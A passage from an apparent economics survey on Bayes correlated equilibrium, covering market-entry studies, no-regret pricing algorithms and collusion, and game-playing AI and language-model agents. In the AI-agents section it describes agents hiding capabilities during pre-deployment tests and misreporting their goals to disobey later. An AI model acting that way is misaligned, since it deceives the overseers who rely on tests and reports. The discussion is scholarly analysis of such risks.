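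Koh also asks what would happen if 185 poor neighbourhoods in Mississippi with no supermarket nearby gained better access to one. McDonald's had a restaurant in 30% of them. Under the middle assumption, the predicted share after the change is 4% to 23% with Bayes stable equilibrium, a fall of at least 7 percentage points. With BCE, the range is 0% to 67%.

This precision depends on the assumption that firms can change their decisions at little cost. A restaurant might stay open because its owner is satisfied, or because closing it would mean paying off a long lease. Koh treats these costs as small compared with long-run profits. Bayes stable equilibrium is also unsuitable for sealed-bid auctions, where a losing bidder can't raise its bid after seeing the winner's. And some games, such as matching pennies, have no such equilibrium, because one player always wants to change its action.

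### Testing what firms know

An analyst can also narrow a prediction by assuming that firms know more, and then check this assumption against the data. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* measures how far the observed behaviour is from the nearest BCE that the assumption allows, and rejects the assumption if the distance is too large to be due to chance.

The paper applies this test to 1,810 US airline routes in early 2019, each with a major airline's hub at one or both ends. A hub gives an airline lower costs and more loyal customers, and might give it better information about its competitors. The paper tests whether the hub airline knows how profitable the route would be for every airline, while the other airlines know at least their own profitability.

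The paper sorts the routes into 16 types and tests, for each type, the assumption that hub airlines always know their rivals' prospects. It rejects the assumption for 2 types under a very cautious correction for multiple tests, and for 7 under a less cautious one. All the rejections are in large markets or markets where the hub airline has a strong presence, so an economist who relied on the assumption would be wrong in some important markets.

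The test can show that firms know less than an analyst assumed, but it can't prove that they know as much as the analyst assumed. For the other nine types of route, the hub airlines may be well informed, or their behaviour may just happen to be consistent with good information. A mistake in the test's model of the airlines' profits could also cause a rejection.

### Keeping the unknown information fixed

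The predictions about malls allowed for the possibility that the supermarket groups would have completely different information after the malls were gone. That seems too cautious, because closing a mall needn't change what the groups know about each other. In 2019, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proposed a way to hold the players' information fixed without knowing what it is.

In their method, the mediator gives each player two recommendations, one for the game as it is and one for the game after the change. Each player must be willing to follow both recommendations after seeing them both. The recommendations for the current game must also reproduce the behaviour in the data. Past behaviour therefore restricts what the players could have known, which restricts what they might do after the change.

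The example of the investing firm shows how much this can help. Suppose a subsidy raises the firm's profit in the good state from 0.55 to 0.8, while its loss in the bad state stays at 1. If the firm's information can change, it might invest anywhere between 0% and 90% of the time.

Suppose that before the subsidy the firm invested in every good state and in no bad ones, so it must have known the state. If it still knows the state, it will invest exactly 50% of the time, and the subsidy will make no difference. But if the firm never invested before, the range is still 0% to 90%. It may know nothing, or it may often receive news that was slightly too weak to justify investing without the subsidy.

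The supermarket results fall between these extremes. With the best-fitting parameters, fixing the information made Magnolfi and Roncoroni's ranges about 20% narrower on average, and more than 60% narrower in the best case. It hardly affected the range for the change in the highest probability that at least two players enter, which still ran from −41 to +21 percentage points.

The results for the expected number of players in each market are more informative. When information can change, removing the mall lowers the bottom of the range in all eight markets but raises the top in most of them. When information is fixed, the top also falls in most markets. The malls may therefore be attracting supermarkets, although the complete-information model suggested the opposite. The ranges with and without a mall still overlap.

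Assuming that information stays fixed is reasonable when a policy mainly changes payoffs, but less convincing for a new auction format, which might lead bidders to do more research or let them learn more about their rivals. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani therefore allow for any information in both the old and new auctions when they predict the effects of changing the rules. This makes their limits safer, but the old bids can narrow those limits only by providing information about the values.

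## Pricing algorithms that learn from experience

The studies of supermarkets and auctions assumed that firms hold beliefs about their rivals and respond to them as well as they can. A pricing program may instead try out prices, record the profits, and charge the more profitable prices more often. Such programs have no beliefs for the analyst to be unsure about, but a weaker form of BCE still describes their long-run behaviour, provided they learn well enough from their mistakes.

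### Measuring regret

A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned on average by always playing the best single action in hindsight. After N rounds, as Hartline (2026) defines it in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, it is

(1/N) × [the highest total that any single action would have earned − the total the player did earn].

Suppose two sellers compete for one customer a day, who buys from whichever is cheaper. The goods cost nothing to supply. One seller can charge 3, 5 or 6, and has this record after four days:

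| Day | Rival's price | Seller's price | Profit | Profit at 3 | Profit at 5 | Profit at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | | 11 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

The seller would have earned 12 instead of 11 by always charging 3 or always charging 6, so its regret is ¼ a day. This calculation assumes that the rival would have charged the same prices whatever the seller charged.

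Now suppose the seller had charged 3, 5, 3 and 5. It would have earned 16, more than any fixed price would have earned, so it would have no regret. But on both of the days when it charged 5, it would have earned more by charging 6. *Swap regret* measures this kind of mistake. It is the most a player could have gained on average by replacing each action, every time it was used, with some other action. Here, replacing 5 with 6 raises the four-day total to 18, so swap regret is ½ per day.

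### How an algorithm can keep regret low

A learning algorithm that must cope with any environment has to randomise. Hartline shows that every predictable method can fail badly, including the obvious one of charging whichever price would have earned the most so far. If the action the algorithm is about to choose always yields 0 and all the others yield 1, the algorithm earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 at least half the time.

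One method that works, *exponential weights*, starts by giving every price the same weight. After each round, it multiplies each price's weight by a factor that increases with the profit that price would have earned. It chooses each price with probability proportional to its weight. With the three prices above and a highest possible profit of 6, Hartline's bound on expected regret is about 1.26 a day after 100 days and 0.13 a day after 10,000 days, whatever the rival does.

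This version requires knowing what the other prices would have earned. A seller that sees only its own profit can estimate this by trying every price now and then. When it charges a price that had a 10% chance of being chosen, it multiplies the profit by ten, which makes the estimates right on average. Learning this way is slower, but the bound after 10,000 days is still only about 0.29. In both versions, the seller doesn't need to know the rival's costs or strategy, or even that there is a rival.

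### Average play approaches the BCCE set

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, connect regret to a weaker form of BCE, Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (BCCE). They use the version that treats each type separately. A BCCE must satisfy the same consistency condition as a BCE, but its obedience condition is easier to meet. For every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

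Σ ν(a, t, θ) [uᵢ(a, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the payoff states, the other players' types and *everyone's* actions, including player i's own. A BCE has a separate condition for each recommended action. Here a single sum covers them all, because the player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

The theorem is that every type's regret vanishes in the long run if and only if average play approaches the set of BCCEs. The proof is short:

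1. Record the payoff state, the types and the actions in every round, and work out how often each combination has occurred.
2. Chance draws the states and types with fixed probabilities, so their frequencies approach those probabilities. This is consistency.
3. Take one type of one player and one fixed alternative. Regret against that alternative is an average over rounds of what the player would have gained from it. Rounds with the same combination have the same gain, so the average equals the sum of each gain times the frequency of its combination. Apart from its sign, this is the sum in the obedience condition.
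4. If no type has any regret left in the limit, the frequencies can therefore approach only distributions that satisfy the condition. If they approach such distributions, no type has any regret left.

This argument does not depend on the players' beliefs. The long-run frequencies of the states replace the common prior, which no player needs to hold. Each player must know its own possible actions and observe its own signal and payoff, but players may use different algorithms. Lomys and Magnolfi also show that vanishing regret still leads to BCCE when the states are not independent from one round to the next, as long as their frequencies converge.

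When each player has only two actions, BCCE and BCE are the same. The limits from the beach game therefore also hold in the long run if no-regret algorithms run the vans. The beach is empty on at most half of hot days, and both vans are there on at most two thirds of wet days.

With more than two actions, BCCE can allow much more behaviour than BCE. For this case, Lomys and Magnolfi also prove that average play approaches the set of BCEs if and only if swap regret vanishes.

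### Play can wander for ever

By the theorem, average play approaches a *set*, but the players need not settle down. In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors example, two players take turns switching to whatever beats the other's last move, so they cycle through the same six combinations forever. Average play approaches a correlated equilibrium in which the six are equally likely, but anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round.

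Even the average may never settle. Suppose neither van has a forecast, and Ana goes alone for 10 days, then Ben for 100, then Ana for 1,000, and so on. Neither has any regret in the long run, because each does better than it would by always going or always staying home. Yet Ana's share of the days so far keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%, so an analyst's findings would depend heavily on whether the record ended after one of Ana's turns or one of Ben's.

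This makes it harder to estimate payoffs from observed play, because statisticians usually treat data as repeated draws from one fixed distribution, and there may be no such distribution here. Lomys and Magnolfi instead use the known speed at which learning algorithms reduce their regret. They relax each obedience condition by the regret that might remain after N rounds, and keep every set of payoffs for which some relaxed BCCE matches the observed frequencies.

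The method needs a lot of data if the analyst allows for the worst case, in which sellers learn slowly. In a simulated market, two sellers chose among five prices from 4 to 8, and their costs had a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 1. After 500,000 rounds, the method still could not rule out a standard deviation as high as 9.3. After 4 million, it narrowed the mean to between 2.83 and 3.15, and the standard deviation to between 0.83 and 1.61. But the simulated sellers learned much faster than the worst case. When Lomys and Magnolfi used the sellers' actual regret, 100,000 rounds gave more precise estimates than 4 million had under the worst case.

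### Used phones on Swappa

Lomys and Magnolfi apply the method to Swappa, an online marketplace where independent sellers offer used smartphones. They collected 259,102 daily prices of popular iPhones from 4,980 sellers from July to December 2023. They used all the data to estimate how a phone's price affects its chance of selling, and then estimated costs for the two largest sellers.

Phones differ in model, storage and condition, so the study measures each price and cost as a difference from what Decluttr, a large reseller, charged for the same kind of phone. It sorts these price differences into five groups and summarises all the competing phones in a single number, which it treats as a random draw that doesn't depend on what the seller does.

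The main assumption is that each seller's regret vanishes for every level of cost. This means that a seller could not have made systematically higher profits by always charging the same price for phones that cost it a given amount.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per phone | $512 to $540 | $436 to $465 | – |
| Average markup, all phones | $21 to $45 | $25 to $51 | – |
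| Markup, iPhone 13 | $29 to $53 | $42 to $69 | $82 to $136 |
| Markup, iPhone 12 | $52 to $76 | $37 to $63 | $84 to $114 |
| Markup, iPhone 11 | $52 to $76 | $32 to $58 | $58 to $83 |

The average markups of $21 to $51 per device are roughly 4% to 10% of the price. Markups look higher for Gazelle, a company that buys used phones from the public and resells them. The difference is clear for the iPhone 13 and 12, but for the iPhone 11 Gazelle's range overlaps with Seller 1's. Gazelle's figures are also rougher, because they are based on the assumption that handling and repairs add 10% to 30% to what it pays for a phone.

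Lomys and Magnolfi assume that the two sellers use learning algorithms, though nobody observed this, because large sellers who make thousands of pricing decisions are the most likely to use such tools. The estimates don't strictly require software, since a person who prices well also has little regret. But the width of the ranges depends on how fast the sellers learn, and they take that speed from the theory of algorithms.

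The study also tells us less about competition between algorithms than the theorem might suggest. If rivals' prices are random draws that have nothing to do with the seller's own, no mixture of prices can beat the best single one. A seller without regret must then charge the most profitable price for each cost almost every time, as in an ordinary model of a profit-maximising shop. (The results were very similar when Lomys and Magnolfi relaxed the assumption about rivals' prices.)

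For the same reason, the low markups are not evidence that the sellers compete. The method infers costs from the assumption that sellers have no profitable price cuts left. If the sellers were keeping prices high together, they would be passing up profitable cuts, and the method would overestimate their costs and underestimate their markups. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method mainly for markets with many sellers, where collusion is less likely.

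### High prices without regret

Some economists have proposed treating a lack of regret as a sign that pricing algorithms are not colluding. Nisan and Zerah (2026) show in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that colluding algorithms can pass this test if regret is measured against fixed prices.

In their simplest market, two sellers have no costs and every customer buys from one of them. A seller who charges p when the rival charges r gets a share of the customers equal to

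1/(1 + e^(p − r)).

Sellers with equal prices therefore split the market, and a seller whose price is lower by 1 gets 73% of it. At the competitive price of 2, neither seller wants to change its price, and each earns 1. Because customers always buy from one of the two sellers, colluding sellers could raise their profits without limit.

Suppose both sellers always charge 10 and each earns 5. Either could have earned about 7 by charging 8, so each has a regret of about 2. Sellers without regret therefore can't both keep charging 10.

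But they can if they sometimes charge even more. Suppose both charge 10 in ten rounds out of eleven and 100 in the other. Each then earns 5 when the price is 10 and 50 when it is 100, for an average of 9.1. A fixed price can exploit only one of these situations. A price of about 8 undercuts the rival's 10 but earns little extra when the rival charges 100, and averages 7.1. A price of about 95 earns a lot when the rival charges 100 but sells almost nothing otherwise, and averages 8.6. Neither seller has any regret, even though both always charge at least five times the competitive price.

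Nisan and Zerah prove that a pattern of this kind exists above any given price, and that algorithms with vanishing regret can produce it. For example, both algorithms could follow the same timetable of prices, each switching to exponential weights if the other departs from it. This looks more like a cartel carrying out an agreement than two programs learning independently. The proof shows that vanishing regret doesn't guarantee competition, but it leaves open whether ordinary learning algorithms ever collude this way.

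Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard no-regret algorithms, one of them a form of exponential weights, for a million rounds in a similar market where customers could also decline to buy. Prices reliably approached the competitive level. *Q-learning*, a different kind of algorithm that estimates how a price will affect future profits as well as current ones, reached collusive prices in the same market. In a well-known 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learning sellers typically gained about 70% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring.

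### Giving up dominated prices

Nisan and Zerah then look for a property that explains why the standard algorithms compete. They call a learner *domination-avoiding* if it almost never chooses an action when some other action would have earned more in nearly every round so far.

The pattern of 10s and 100s fails this test. A price of 95 would have earned more than 100 in every round, so a domination-avoiding seller stops charging 100. A price of 8 would have earned more than 10 in only ten rounds out of eleven, so the sellers may keep charging 10 at first. But once neither seller charges 100, 8 earns more than 10 every time, and the sellers abandon 10 as well.

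The same thing happens step by step if the sellers choose whole-number prices from 1 to 10. A price of 9 earns more than 10 whatever the rival does, so both stop charging 10. After that, 8 always earns more than 9, and so on down to 4, which earns less than 3. At the other end, 2 always earns more than 1, so only 2 and 3 are left.

Nisan and Zerah prove that if two domination-avoiding sellers have the same costs and face this type of demand, the share of rounds in which their prices are within two steps of the competitive price approaches 100%. In other games, such learners eventually stop using any action that this kind of repeated elimination removes.

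Many standard algorithms have this property, including exponential weights. So do versions that keep a separate record for each of a limited number of situations, such as each price the rival might have charged yesterday. Memory alone therefore does not explain why Q-learning sellers can collude. Nisan and Zerah point to foresight, since a Q-learning seller can pass up a profitable price cut today because earlier cuts led to low profits later.

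Pricing algorithms may also reach high prices without foresight. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites studies in which Q-learning programs set high prices because of systematic errors in their estimates, even though they had too little memory to punish a rival.

Avoiding dominated actions also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In the beach game without forecasts, going is better on some days and staying home on others, so neither action is dominated. Two vans that avoid dominated actions could both go every day and lose 1 on average, which vanishing regret rules out. The two properties are separate, but Anagnostides and Zheng (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* that one large family of standard algorithms has both.

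### What swap regret adds

Vanishing swap regret implies both of the other properties. A seller that follows the pattern of 10s and 100s has high swap regret, because charging 8 whenever it now charges 10, and 95 whenever it now charges 100, would raise its average profit by about 5.9. Nisan and Zerah prove that every learner with vanishing swap regret is domination-avoiding, so two such sellers reach competitive prices in their market.

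Hartline and colleagues interpret the condition in terms of information. A seller that charges different prices at different times distinguishes between situations, whether or not its programmers intended this. If it has no swap regret, it makes the best use it can of the distinctions its prices reveal. This interpretation applies to learning algorithms a similar argument to Aumann's, which was that correlated equilibrium expresses rational behaviour.

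An algorithm can avoid swap regret by running a separate no-regret learner for each action and combining their recommendations. This slows learning, because the learners have to share the same experience. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) found in simulations that a learner with N actions becomes roughly N times slower. In a game where two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the ordinary learner averaged 0.70 a round and the swap-regret learner 0.36. The ordinary learner was faster to settle on the action that gave it the higher payoff, and the other had to adapt. Adjusting the learning rates to compensate almost eliminated the gap. A firm may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the kind of algorithm that a regulator would prefer.

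Hartline explains that a rival can exploit some ordinary no-regret learners, including exponential weights. The rival behaves one way for a long time and then changes, while the learner keeps relying on outdated averages. A learner without swap regret evaluates each action using only the rounds in which it took that action, so it detects the change sooner. In games where everyone's payoffs are known, a rival cannot gain in the long run by changing its behaviour this way against such a learner.

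### Which claims about collusion hold up

Each condition supports a different claim about Nisan and Zerah's market:

| If both sellers have this property | The analyst can conclude | The analyst can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing regret against fixed prices | They are not keeping prices steady above the competitive level | That their prices are low |
| Avoiding dominated prices | Nearly all their prices end up close to the competitive level | That the same would happen in markets where elimination leaves many prices |
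| Vanishing swap regret | The same, and in any game their average play approaches the set of BCEs | Which BCE, if there are several |

The result requires both sellers to have no swap regret. Suppose one seller always charges 10. A rival without swap regret learns to charge about 8, which is its best response. The fixed-price seller earns about 1.2 and the learner about 7, so both earn more than the 1 they would get from competing, and customers pay at least four times the competitive price. The learner would pass any test of regret, but the fixed-price seller would fail because it could have earned over 5 by undercutting the rival's 8.

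Hartline points out that a seller that fails the test may be trying to lead the market to higher prices, or may just be bad at pricing. A regulator who sees only the prices can't tell which, so failing the test doesn't prove collusion. Hartline therefore uses the test to identify competitive behaviour, which is easier to define than collusion.

A regulator can check for swap regret afterwards from a seller's records, without inspecting its software. But the result depends on the seller's costs. Two sellers who always charge 10 in this market have regret if their goods cost nothing, but none if each unit costs 8. Regulators therefore need independent evidence about costs, or colluding sellers could pass the check by claiming high costs. The same difficulty prevents the Swappa estimates from showing whether the sellers compete.

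Some recent laws and proposals try instead to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information, even implicitly. Hartline and colleagues argue that a complete ban would also prohibit algorithms that compete. They call information *valuable* if it lets a player earn more than any fixed action would. The seller who charged 3, 5, 3 and 5 had valuable information, because it earned 4 a day when no fixed price earned more than 3. They prove that, for any learner with vanishing swap regret and any opponent from a broad class that adjusts gradually, there are games in which average play never gets close to a correlated equilibrium without valuable information. This happens even though each player sees only its own payoffs. Anagnostides and Zheng extend the result beyond gradual learners by showing that in some games with many players, *any* method needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially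 with the number of players.

These results concern specially constructed games. In Nisan and Zerah's market, the sellers end up charging nearly constant prices, which leave little valuable information for anyone to use. The theorems are therefore a good argument against banning every pattern an algorithm might use to learn about its rivals. They don't justify letting competitors feed confidential sales data into the same pricing software, because the learning algorithms in the theorems never receive such data.

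## Neural and language-model agents

Suppose Ana and Ben each leave the nightly decision about the beach to an AI agent. An analyst who doesn't know what the two agents believe about each other can still calculate the limits BCE places on their behaviour. But those limits also depend on four assumptions that are harder to defend for AI agents than for ice-cream sellers: the analyst knows the agents' payoffs, the agents choose well given what they know, their beliefs are consistent with each other, and they play only once.

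### Unknown goals

A developer can write an agent's reward formula and still not know what the trained agent will pursue. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) therefore make the agent's goal part of its private type, along with its beliefs, the actions it can take and the information it can get. If the agent's choices are coherent enough, an analyst can describe them as if it were maximising something, though Bergemann and his coauthors don't claim that it literally wants anything.

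The analyst can treat the agent's goal as part of the payoff state, as with any uncertain payoff. Suppose an AI agent now decides for the firm that earns 0.55 by investing in the good state and loses 1 by investing in the bad one. The agent probably cares about profit, but there is a chance of up to 10% that training has made it favour growth, so that it wants to invest in both states. The agent knows its own goal.

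| | Agent certainly wants profit | Up to 10% chance that it wants growth |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of investing | 0 to 78% | 0 to 80% |
| Highest chance of investing in the bad state | 55% | 60% |
| Lowest share of investments made in the good state | 65% | 50% |

The last row changes most because a profit-seeking agent might never invest. All the investments would then come from growth-seeking agents, which ignore the state. It also matters that the analyst doesn't know how likely an agent is to seek growth. If the analyst knew that chance was exactly 10%, the overall chance of investing would have to be at least 10%.

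The limits widen further if the agent doesn't know its own goal, perhaps because it is still learning which outcomes bring rewards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that investing earns it 1 in both states. The agent may then follow a recommendation to invest partly because of this possibility, and the highest overall chance of investing rises to 90%. If the analyst can't put any limit on the chance of a growth goal, BCE rules out nothing.

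Goals shared by several agents are a particular problem. Suppose each van's agent has a 10% chance of caring only about sales and going to the beach every day. If the two agents' goals are independent, both vans can be at the beach on up to 67% of wet days, hardly more than the original two thirds. If both agents run on the same model and always have the same goal, the limit rises to 70%.

Testing the agents first can narrow these ranges. An agent can't fake a capability it lacks, but it can hide one it has. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, a designer tests an agent before deciding what to allow it to do. The designer does as well as if it knew the agent's type when more capable agents are better aligned, but testing achieves nothing when they are worse aligned, because they can pass as less capable ones.

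### Do the agents follow good advice?

In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation at the University of Warwick, Sampat (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on a long series of two-action coordination games. Each network received the payoffs and a private recommendation from a mediator. At first, training reduced each network's regret against its best single action.

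The networks learned to ignore the mediator. Sampat made the signal larger, forced the networks to process it together with the payoffs, and replaced the opponent's probabilities with sampled moves, but each time the networks chose the same action whatever the mediator recommended, and the success rate was 0%. The success rate reached 43% when training began with games in which obeying the mediator made both players better off than any Nash equilibrium.

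This does not show that the networks optimised badly, because if both players always choose the same action in a coordination game, neither gains by following a mediator's advice. That outcome is itself a correlated equilibrium, so an analyst's limits on behaviour would still hold, but a designer who was counting on the advice would fail.

Sampat then changed the training objective to penalise any gain a player could make by departing from a recommendation. The networks passed the test in an average of 79% of unseen games, ranging from 68% to 90% across 100 checkpoints. To pass, both networks had to respond differently to the two recommendations and give the recommended action the higher probability.

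That is a lenient test. In the one game that Sampat shows in detail, a network followed one recommendation about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The new objective, as written, compares the recommended action with the alternatives, regardless of which action the network takes. The objective can therefore fall to zero, as it did early in training, while the networks still often depart from the recommendations.

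Language models have their own difficulties with optimising. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites Yamin and colleagues' finding that models' decisions don't fit the probabilities they state, and Ge and colleagues' finding that models' choices between gambles depend heavily on the prompt. Kang describes a language model as a sampler rather than an optimiser: it draws one guess about its opponent from its beliefs and responds as if that guess were certain.

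How much the agent can lose this way depends on how unsure it is. Kang shows that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two separate guesses would differ. An agent that assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two hypotheses can lose up to 0.32, and one that assigns 99% and 1% can lose up to 0.02.

An analyst can allow for such losses by relaxing obedience. If each van's agent may do up to 0.2 a day worse than it would by staying home, both vans can be at the beach on up to 80% of wet days instead of two thirds. Tests could show how large the allowance should be, but only for situations like those in the tests.

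### A theorem about reasoning agents

Nobody can make every developer train its agents in the same way, so it would be useful to know that agents settle into stable behaviour without this. Kang proves that they do under certain conditions. Each agent keeps a finite list of strategies that the other might be using. In every round it updates their probabilities, samples one, and plans its best long-run response. The proof has three steps:

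1. As evidence accumulates, the agent becomes nearly certain of the other's true strategy.
2. Sampling then almost always picks that strategy, so the agent's response is nearly the best one.
3. When this is true of every agent, play from some round onwards stays close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

The first step requires the true strategy to be on the list. The wrong strategies must also keep making predictions measurably different from the true strategy's about the moves that occur, and no strategy on the list may give any move zero probability. The theorem excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium unless players randomise.

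Kang tested the idea with two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game between two shops that choose when to run promotions, a game between a helper and someone who may work or shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor goods. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the scores are averages over rounds 161 to 180 across 20 matches.

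The model either chose an action directly, predicted the other agent's next move and responded to it, or used the full procedure with long-run planning. In the first test, any action pair from a one-round equilibrium or from a chosen cooperative plan counted as a success. In the second, the agents were given a cooperative plan in the prompt and told to expect each other to follow it, and only actions from that plan counted.

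| | Any equilibrium: direct | Any: one step ahead | Any: long-run | Set plan: direct | Set plan: one step ahead | Set plan: long-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 100% | 88% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Promotions | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Helper | 65% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Buyer and seller | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

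The first test is easy to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, so two players choosing by coin toss would score 50%. The direct version's 60% is unimpressive, and in two games it scored zero. The model needed at least a prompt telling it to predict and respond, and for the set plans it usually needed a planning procedure that simulated future rounds. This weakens the paper's claim that off-the-shelf agents reach equilibrium by themselves.

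One of the perfect scores is also puzzling, because the agents always cooperated when the prompt described a cooperative plan. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and an agent that looks only one step ahead should defect whatever it expects the other player to do. Kang suggests that optimistic beliefs explain the cooperation, but even an agent certain that the other player will cooperate would earn more by defecting. The agents may simply have been following the prompt.

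The second test is closer to a test of obedience, but both agents received the same plan, so it doesn't show whether language models follow *private* recommendations when doing so is in their interest. The researcher also supplied the agents' beliefs, which were correct if both followed the plan, so the test provides little evidence about agents whose beliefs are unknown.

Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Under the cooperative plan in the promotions game, the shops take turns cutting prices and start a price war if either breaks the pattern. This plan is stable, but customers might prefer the shops to compete.

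### What happens if the beliefs are wrong

In the beach game without forecasts, a van makes 1 on average if it is alone and −1 if another van is there. Ana's agent considers two possibilities, that Ben's van goes to the beach on 90% of days or on 10% of days. It actually goes every other day.

On days when the two hypotheses are equally likely, Ana's agent goes half the time, but Ben's van is always there on those days. After seeing the van, the agent is 90% sure that Ben usually goes, so the next day it goes only 10% of the time, although the beach is free. The new observation then cancels the old one and the cycle starts again. Ana loses 0.2 a day on average, but she could make 0 by staying home or 0.5 by going on Ben's days off.

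More experience never helps, because the true strategy isn't on the list. In a BCE, every player does at least as well as they would by always staying home, so the result also lies outside the set of BCEs. Kang's conclusion therefore doesn't hold if the analyst knows nothing about the agents' beliefs. An analyst with a record of play would do better to check the agents' regret, which doesn't depend on their beliefs.

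Beliefs can also be wrong without producing any visible errors. In Kang's main theorem, the agents know their own payoffs and see every move. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, review what happens when agents must learn their rewards and see only part of what others do. A theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1995 then guarantees only that separately learning Bayesian agents approach a *subjective correlated equilibrium*. This has two conditions:

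- Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own model of the world.
- Each agent's model correctly predicts what that agent will observe if it keeps to its strategy.

The equilibrium is "correlated" because the agents' private histories work like a mediator's messages. It is "subjective" because an agent's model may be completely wrong about actions the agent never takes. Suppose each van's agent predicts that going to the beach always loses 5. Neither ever goes, so neither learns that going alone would make 1 on average. The beach is empty on every hot day, whereas in a BCE it can be empty on at most half of them.

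Such mistakes are harmless if the agents know their payoffs and see every move, in the sense that some ordinary Nash equilibrium produces the same behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this no longer holds when agents must also predict their own rewards, because a false belief about an untried action can keep an agent from ever trying it.

Kang's version of the theorem for unknown payoffs assumes that this problem doesn't arise. It requires every wrong hypothesis about the payoffs to keep making different predictions from the correct one about the rewards the agent actually receives. A hypothesis that is wrong only about an action pair that never occurs can't meet this condition. Kang's simulated agents considered payoff tables that might be wrong in a single cell, so the condition fails once play settles on one action pair. With noisy payoffs, the agents still followed the set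 plan in 71% to 98% of late rounds, which the theorem doesn't explain.

Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone cooperator loses 5. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent is either a copy that will make the same choice or a stranger that will defect. By this reasoning, cooperating is better if the agent is more than 62.5% sure it faces a copy.

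Obedience excludes such reasoning because it compares two actions while holding the other player's behaviour fixed. An analyst who applies BCE to copies of the same model therefore assumes that the agents don't reason this way. In Long and Teplica's experiment, models contributed different amounts when told that they faced a copy of themselves, which is a reason to check that assumption.

### Play over several stages

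In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only BCE is mutual defection, whatever the players know. Kang's long-run planners cooperated in 98% of late rounds, but they were playing a 200-round game, so the one-round prediction doesn't apply to them.

Makris and Renou extend BCE to such games in *Information design in multi-stage games*. The mediator makes recommendations at every stage, and they may depend on the current and past states and on everything the players have done and been told. In its stricter form, the obedience condition is

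E[uᵢ | hᵢ, obey from now on] ≥ E[uᵢ | hᵢ, switch to plan d],

where hᵢ is everything player i has seen so far and d is any other plan for the rest of the game. It must hold even after someone has disobeyed, so the mediator can't rely on threats that nobody would carry out.

For example, suppose the council holds a fair on Saturday at which any van would lose money, and the beach game follows on Sunday. In a BCE of Saturday's game alone, nobody attends the fair. But the mediator can reward Ana for attending by giving her a perfect forecast for Sunday and telling Ben to stay home, which is worth ½ × 4 = 2 to her. If she skips the fair, the mediator gives her no forecast and sends Ben to the beach, so she earns nothing. Both players are willing to follow these Sunday recommendations, so Ana may attend a fair that costs her up to 2.

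In *Sequential Information Design* (2020), Laura Doval and Jeffrey Ely also allow for an analyst who doesn't know the order of moves. This can matter for AI agents if one can read another's output before acting. In Kang's helper game, the payoffs are these, with the helper's first:

| | Recipient works | Recipient shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Don't help | 1, −2 | −1, −3 |

If both choose at once, helping is dominant and the recipient shirks, so the helper gets 0. If the recipient sees the helper's choice first, the helper does better by refusing, because the recipient then works and the helper gets 1. An analyst who wrongly assumed simultaneous moves would have ruled out this outcome.

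An agent's goals may also change between stages. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) studies the problem this creates for designers. An agent might misreport its goal at one stage to gain more from disobeying at a later one, so the designer can't deter lying and disobedience separately.

### Steering agents with advice and payments

A mediator who can also pay the players has a way to remove bad equilibria. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, use a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each can play safe:

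| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare, because a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If the mediator promises to pay 0.7 to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare, hunting stag is the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players then hunt stag, so the mediator never has to pay.

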